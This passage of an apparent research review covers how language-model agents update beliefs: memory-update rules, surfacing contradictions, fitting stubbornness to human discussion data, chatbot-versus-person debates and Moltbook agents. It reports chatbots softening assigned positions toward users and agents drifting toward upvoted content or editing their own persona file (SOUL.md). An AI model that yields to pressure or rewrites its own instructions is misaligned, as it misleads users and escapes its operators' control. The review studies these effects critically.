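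Zhong and colleagues also compared their fixed update formulas with a version in which the language model decided entirely for itself what to store. Letting the model decide lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points on two existing tests of conversational memory, and on one of them it also made the variation between runs twenty times as large. This result is better evidence for explicit rules than a smooth stance curve is, because accuracy on these questions was not built into the formulas.

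*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) uses three rates of forgetting. Confidence in a lasting trait falls by about 1% a day, so half of it remains after 69 days. For preferences tied to a project or situation, half remains after 7 days, and for passing goals, after 1.4 days. Forgetting depends on the time elapsed, not the number of messages, so forty messages in one afternoon cause almost no forgetting. After nine days without messages, a lasting trait still has 91% of its confidence and a passing goal has about 1%.

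Their system also decides how widely a new statement applies. If a user asks for short answers in team meetings, the system can apply that preference only to meetings and keep the old preference for detail elsewhere. A learned component chooses between these options and sometimes asks the user. In the table, genuine changes are those a system's responses should have reflected, and false updates come from sarcasm, typing errors or weak evidence.

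| System | Genuine changes followed (%) | False updates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval that favours recent statements | 85.7 | 41.2 |
| New statement replaces contradicted one | 81.5 | 24.1 |
| Learned component with a single-layer memory | 82.1 | 12.4 |
| CAPTURE | 83.5 | 8.9 |

The method that favoured recent statements followed slightly more genuine changes than CAPTURE did, but it made more than four times as many false updates. The system in the third row had no separate speeds of forgetting, so its results show that most of the improvement came from training on labelled examples. CAPTURE's separate layers still helped, as removing them took 5.4 points off the share of genuine changes it followed. When Hossain and colleagues let training set the three speeds, the speeds drifted towards a single value and that share fell by 3.1 points, so they fixed the speeds in advance.

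The test episodes were synthetic and came from the same generator as the training data, but with different users and topics. On an independent set of simulated six-month histories, favouring recent statements scored 0.79 at revising beliefs, about the same as CAPTURE (0.78), but CAPTURE was better at resolving contradictions (0.72 compared with 0.58).

The three speeds suggest that a debating agent's core commitments, views on specific cases and reactions to the latest message should not all fade at the same rate, which a single forgetting factor cannot represent. The result does not carry over directly to debate, though, because users have authority over their own preferences, whereas an opponent's statement that an agent should change its mind is not evidence that it should.

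### Showing agents a contradiction

When two stored facts conflict, many memory systems choose one and pass only that one to the language model. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, compared this with showing agents all the conflicting claims, including who made each one, how well supported it was and whether a later claim had replaced it. In both conditions, three agents then debated for two rounds and a judge gave the final answer, and everything else after retrieval was the same.

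The questions concerned facts from long conversations. For 122 of them, the researchers added a false claim that contradicted the stored answer and was dated 30 days later. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one. The average score was 0.12 when the memory kept only one claim and 0.46 when it showed the conflict. The number of answers that used the false claim fell from 22 to 7. Both versions used about the same amount of text. One likely reason for the improvement is that debate cannot recover the correct claim once the memory has discarded it.

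These results come from a second run, with a limit of 200 stored facts considered per question. Khan and colleagues first used a limit of 40 and found a much smaller gain of 0.04 across all questions. At that limit, the memory retrieved the planted contradiction in only 12 of 51 affected cases, so the two versions usually gave the agents identical text. At 200, it retrieved the contradiction in 40 of the 51. In a replication with encyclopedia articles, the gain was 0.11 on questions where a conflict reached the agents, but it was not statistically clear over the full set.

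Filtering out false claims before storage by scoring each new claim's credibility did not help, and at the higher limit it lowered accuracy by 0.075. The false claims mentioned people and things already in memory, so they looked more credible than true statements about something new. Khan and colleagues conclude that the program should compare a new claim with the one it contradicts instead of scoring it alone. The Belief Engine also scores each claim alone, so a familiar but false argument could gain weight in the same way.

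The Belief Engine keeps claims on both sides and shows the model a selection of each. But the formula sets the stance before the model sees them, so the model can discuss the contradiction but not resolve it. Khan and colleagues' result suggests giving the model more influence over the stance when the question has a factual answer. The result is weaker support for doing so with opinions, because a model that weighs the arguments itself may return to the view it learned in training.

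The planted claim was also always newer and false, so this part of the test rewarded agents for keeping the older answer. In the tests of PreCoMem and CAPTURE, the newer statement was often true, and keeping the older one was then a mistake. A fairer test would mix the two cases, so that an agent could not do well by always preferring older claims or always preferring newer ones.

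## Comparison with human discussions and with agents on live platforms

Researchers who can set an agent's stubbornness still have to choose a level. If the agent stands in for a person, they could choose the level at which its opinions shift as much as people's do in the same discussion. This would make the agent more realistic but not necessarily better at weighing evidence, because people also ignore sound arguments and change their minds for poor reasons.

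### Human groups and their simulated copies

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far people's opinions moved when 2,832 participants in the United States held discussions in anonymous groups of four. Each participant first rated a statement privately on a six-point scale, from "certainly disagree" (1) to "certainly agree" (6), and explained the rating. In each of three rounds, participants wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes with a different member of their group each round. After the third round, they privately rated the statement again.

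After the researchers removed incomplete and off-topic sessions, the dataset contained 2,788 people in 697 groups. The groups discussed 107 statements on which Americans disagree, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." The dataset included the messages each participant received and the opinions they reported privately. Social-media records usually lack at least one of these.

The researchers then built an agent to simulate each participant. Each agent received its participant's demographic details, first rating, explanation and first post, then held the rest of the discussion with the agents simulating the other three group members. The researchers measured convergence by the change in spread, the standard deviation of a group's four opinions. For example, if a group's ratings are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the spread falls by about 0.3 when one person moves from 5 to 4.

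| | Change in spread, public posts | Change in spread, private ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on human discussions | −0.11 | −0.06 |

In private ratings, Llama's groups converged more than three times as much as human groups. The difference in public posts is less certain, because it is only 0.10 and the two averages have standard errors of 0.14 and 0.17. A DeGroot model fitted for comparison converged even more than Llama, with a change of −0.37 in public posts. Chuang and colleagues found excessive convergence in other language models too, but their most detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

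The agents converged more in their private ratings than in their posts, so politeness towards other agents does not easily explain the convergence. However, the two columns use different measures, since a judge model scored the posts and the agents rated themselves.

At first, one participant certainly disagreed that mainstream news organisations do a good job, and in the third round still called them very biased. The participant's Llama copy announced "a change of heart" and ended at 6, the opposite end of the scale. Both people and agents tended to move towards the opinion of their first partner, but the agents moved too far. The agents' prompts contained the person's initial opinion and reasons throughout the discussion, so keeping an initial stance in the context does not guarantee that an agent will hold it as firmly as a person would.

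Training Llama to predict what participants wrote next removed most of the excess convergence. The trained copy of the participant who distrusted the news stayed at 1. The improvement extended to groups and topics that the training had not covered, and to small Qwen and Mistral models. But matching the average convergence does not show that agents change their minds for the same reasons as people. A model could approximate that average by learning that most people hardly change their opinions, whatever they hear. Chuang and colleagues report that, after training, there were still differences in how individual opinions changed.

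### Replaying the human discussions

Yang and colleagues replayed 2,495 participants' discussions through the Belief Engine to examine how individuals changed their opinions. Of these, 1,379 participants (55%) gave the same rating before and after the discussion, and 1,116 changed their rating. Because every participant took part in a discussion, the data cannot show how many would have changed their rating without one.

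For each person, the program started from the initial private rating and added the arguments in the posts and messages that the person received, in their original order. It generated no new conversation and ignored what the person wrote. The researchers tried 13 values of uptake, which is the weight given to new arguments, and 13 values of anchoring, which in this test multiplies the log-odds of the initial rating. With an anchoring of 0.5, someone whose initial rating was "certainly agree" would start the replay at "probably agree".

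Yang and colleagues chose the settings on some groups and tested them on the others. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight, on a stance scale from −1 to 1. One step on the six-point scale corresponds to between 0.27 and 0.49 on the stance scale. The linear rule adds the evidence, multiplied by a single fitted weight, to the unchanged initial rating.

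| Participants | Number | Predicting no change | Linear rule | Belief Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.488 | 0.466 |
| Moved with the evidence | 542 | 0.718 | 0.689 | 0.395 |
| Moved against the evidence | 400 | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.662 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.006 |

Another 174 people changed their rating after receiving weak or mixed evidence. The table includes them only in the first row.

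Across all participants, the Belief Engine reduced the error by only about 5% compared with predicting that nobody would change. It reduced the error by 45% for people who moved with the evidence, but Yang and colleagues put people in this group because their final opinion had moved in the direction of the arguments they received. The 45% result is not a forecast, since no one could have known before the discussion who would belong to the group. Testing on held-out participants does not solve this problem, because the researchers used those participants' final opinions to sort them too.

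In an extreme case, this selection can make a rule look perfect even when arguments have no influence. Suppose everyone who changes their opinion moves by 0.6 in a random direction. About half of them will happen to move in the direction of the arguments they heard. For this half, a rule that moves everyone by 0.6 in that direction makes no errors, while predicting no change gives an error of 0.6.

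In the real data, 58% of those who moved after receiving clear evidence moved in its direction, which is some sign of influence. But this share would probably exceed 50% even without persuasion. Someone who begins at "certainly agree" can only move toward disagreement, and is also likely to hear opposing arguments because the other group members can only agree as much or less.

The arguments may explain little of even the small improvement for all participants. The linear rule used the same evidence and barely improved on predicting no change. The Belief Engine could also rescale the initial ratings, and the best settings for the whole population combined moderate anchoring with low uptake. Anchoring below 1 pulls every rating towards neutral, which reduces the error if people with extreme ratings tend to give milder ones the second time. For the group that moved against the evidence, the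 error fell from 0.737 to 0.662 with uptake close to zero, so the arguments can have contributed very little to that improvement.

The initial and final ratings also give little information about how a person weighed the arguments. Yang and colleagues looked for pairs of very different settings that produced the same final stance from the same evidence. They found such a pair for 958 of the 2,441 people they could test, and in 869 of these cases the two calculated stances differed by at least 0.20 at some point before the end. An opinion rating after each round would help distinguish the settings.

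An unchanged rating does not prove that a person resisted persuasion. Some of the 1,379 people whose ratings did not change met strong opposing evidence, while others met little. The six-point scale also cannot record changes too small to reach the next answer.

### People arguing with chatbots

In DEBATE, people talked with other people, and agents talked with other agents. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had people argue with chatbots and measured the change on both sides. They recruited 266 US adults and gave each person one of 50 topics, such as whether high schools should require community service.

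One group read a fixed statement against their own opinion and could search the web. A second group debated a standard chatbot, a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the opposite side. The third group debated a personalised version whose instructions also contained the participant's demographic details, self-description, general views and initial opinion. Debates lasted at least ten minutes, and participants had to send at least five messages. The table gives the average size of the change, in either direction, on a five-point scale for the 249 people in the published group results.

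| Group | People | Change in the person | Change in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 83 | 0.75 | none assumed |
| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 82 | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that people barely changed their opinions while the chatbots changed theirs substantially. After allowing for differences between topics, they estimate that debating the standard chatbot added 0.12 points to people's change, which is not statistically significant, and that debating a person changed the chatbot by 1.20 points. But these estimates use different baselines. People are compared with a group that read a fixed statement, whose opinions changed by about 0.75 points, while chatbots are compared with zero because that group had no chatbot. The raw changes are much closer, at 0.87 points for people and 1.19 for chatbots.

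The chatbots' measured change also depends on a starting point that the researchers assigned. They checked that the chatbots argued for the intended side, but had them rate their own opinions only after the conversation. The average starting gap between the person and the standard chatbot was 3.46 points out of a possible 4, so the researchers must have counted the chatbots as starting at or near the end of the scale. If a chatbot with the same instructions would have rated itself one point closer to neutral before the debate, most of the 1.19-point change would reflect the rating method rather than the conversation. Qian notes that a model's answer can also change simply because someone asks again. Asking identical chatbots for a rating without any debate would provide the missing baseline.

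The gap between person and chatbot narrowed in 133 of the 166 debates, without the two exchanging positions. In those 133 debates, the chatbot moved more in 89, the person moved more in 36, and they moved equally in 8. One would expect this pattern from compliant chatbots, but it also results partly from the design, because a chatbot that starts at the end of the scale can only move towards its opponent.

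Jiang and colleagues also write that personalisation clearly increased the shifts in both chatbots and people. The estimated effect on the chatbots was 1.46 points with personalisation and 1.20 without it, each with a standard error of about 0.12. This difference could be due to chance, and the difference for people was only 0.06 points.

A classifier model labelled changes of stance. People and the chatbot both changed stance less often as the debate went on, and the decline was steeper for people. The decline may partly reflect which pairs kept talking, because those that reached a twentieth turn may have been the hardest to persuade. People used emotional appeals more than any other strategy, and the classifier labelled a change in the chatbot's stance after 40% of them. In a published example, a participant called the sale of location data "dystopian", and the chatbot replied that it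 understood the concern and that such collection could feel intrusive. The classifier counted this as a change of stance, although someone with an unchanged opinion could have said the same.

The study shows that chatbots assigned to oppose a person often soften their position, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much more they change position than people do.

### Agents on Moltbook

Experiments like these last less than an hour. Moltbook, a Reddit-style network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, provides much longer records. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes agents that post, comment and vote in the network's topic communities, and also work elsewhere as personal assistants, coding agents and other tools. Two studies follow the same Moltbook agents over time, but they measure what the agents write about or how they write, not whether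 an agent changed its stance on a proposition.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) split the history of every agent with at least ten posts into an early and a late half, and compared the average text embeddings of the two. Most agents changed only modestly, and on average they moved no closer to the platform's typical content. Agents' later posts did not become more like their own most popular earlier posts than they did in a test where the researchers shuffled the votes. After an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day.

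These tests mostly detect changes of subject. They would register a switch from poetry to programming as a large change, but could show almost no change if an agent that wrote about machine consciousness every day reversed its opinion. The comment test would also miss most persuasion, because an agent that accepts an argument may never write about that subject again. The paper is dated 19 February, so the study covers at most a few weeks.

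*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) found that the language of some communities became more alike over 18 weeks. But none of these communities showed significant convergence when the analysis included only agents active in at least ten of those weeks. The communities probably became more alike because similar agents joined or became more active, rather than because long-term members adapted to one another. A study that compared only community averages could mistake this turnover for persuasion. However, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that individual agents drift away from their assigned roles and towards the kinds of content that attract upvotes.

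An agent could post consistently because it holds a stable belief, but also for several other reasons:

- **Fixed instructions.** *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's behaviour depends mainly on a persona file called SOUL.md and hardly responds to social feedback. Editing the file has a large effect, and some agents can edit their own.
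- **Missing memory.** An agent that keeps no record of a discussion starts the next one unchanged. From its posts, it looks the same as an agent that remembers the arguments and rejects them.
- **A human operator.** According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an API key (a software access code) could post on behalf of any registered agent. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) adds that one person may control several agents.

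Agents may also resemble one another because they run on the same language model. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) could not check this, because the field for each agent's software framework was empty for all 171,700 accounts in its data.

The field data show that frequent contact among agents does not by itself make their writing more alike. This is consistent with the strong convergence in laboratory groups, because agents on Moltbook can change the subject or leave, whereas researchers make every agent in a laboratory group discuss the same question and report an opinion on it.

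To measure belief change on such a platform, researchers would need to ask the same agents the same questions before and after showing arguments to a random subset of them. They would also need to know each agent's model, instructions and memory, and whether a person had edited any of these between the two rounds of questions. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) similarly recommends combining field data with simulations that vary prompts, models, memory and the rules of interaction.
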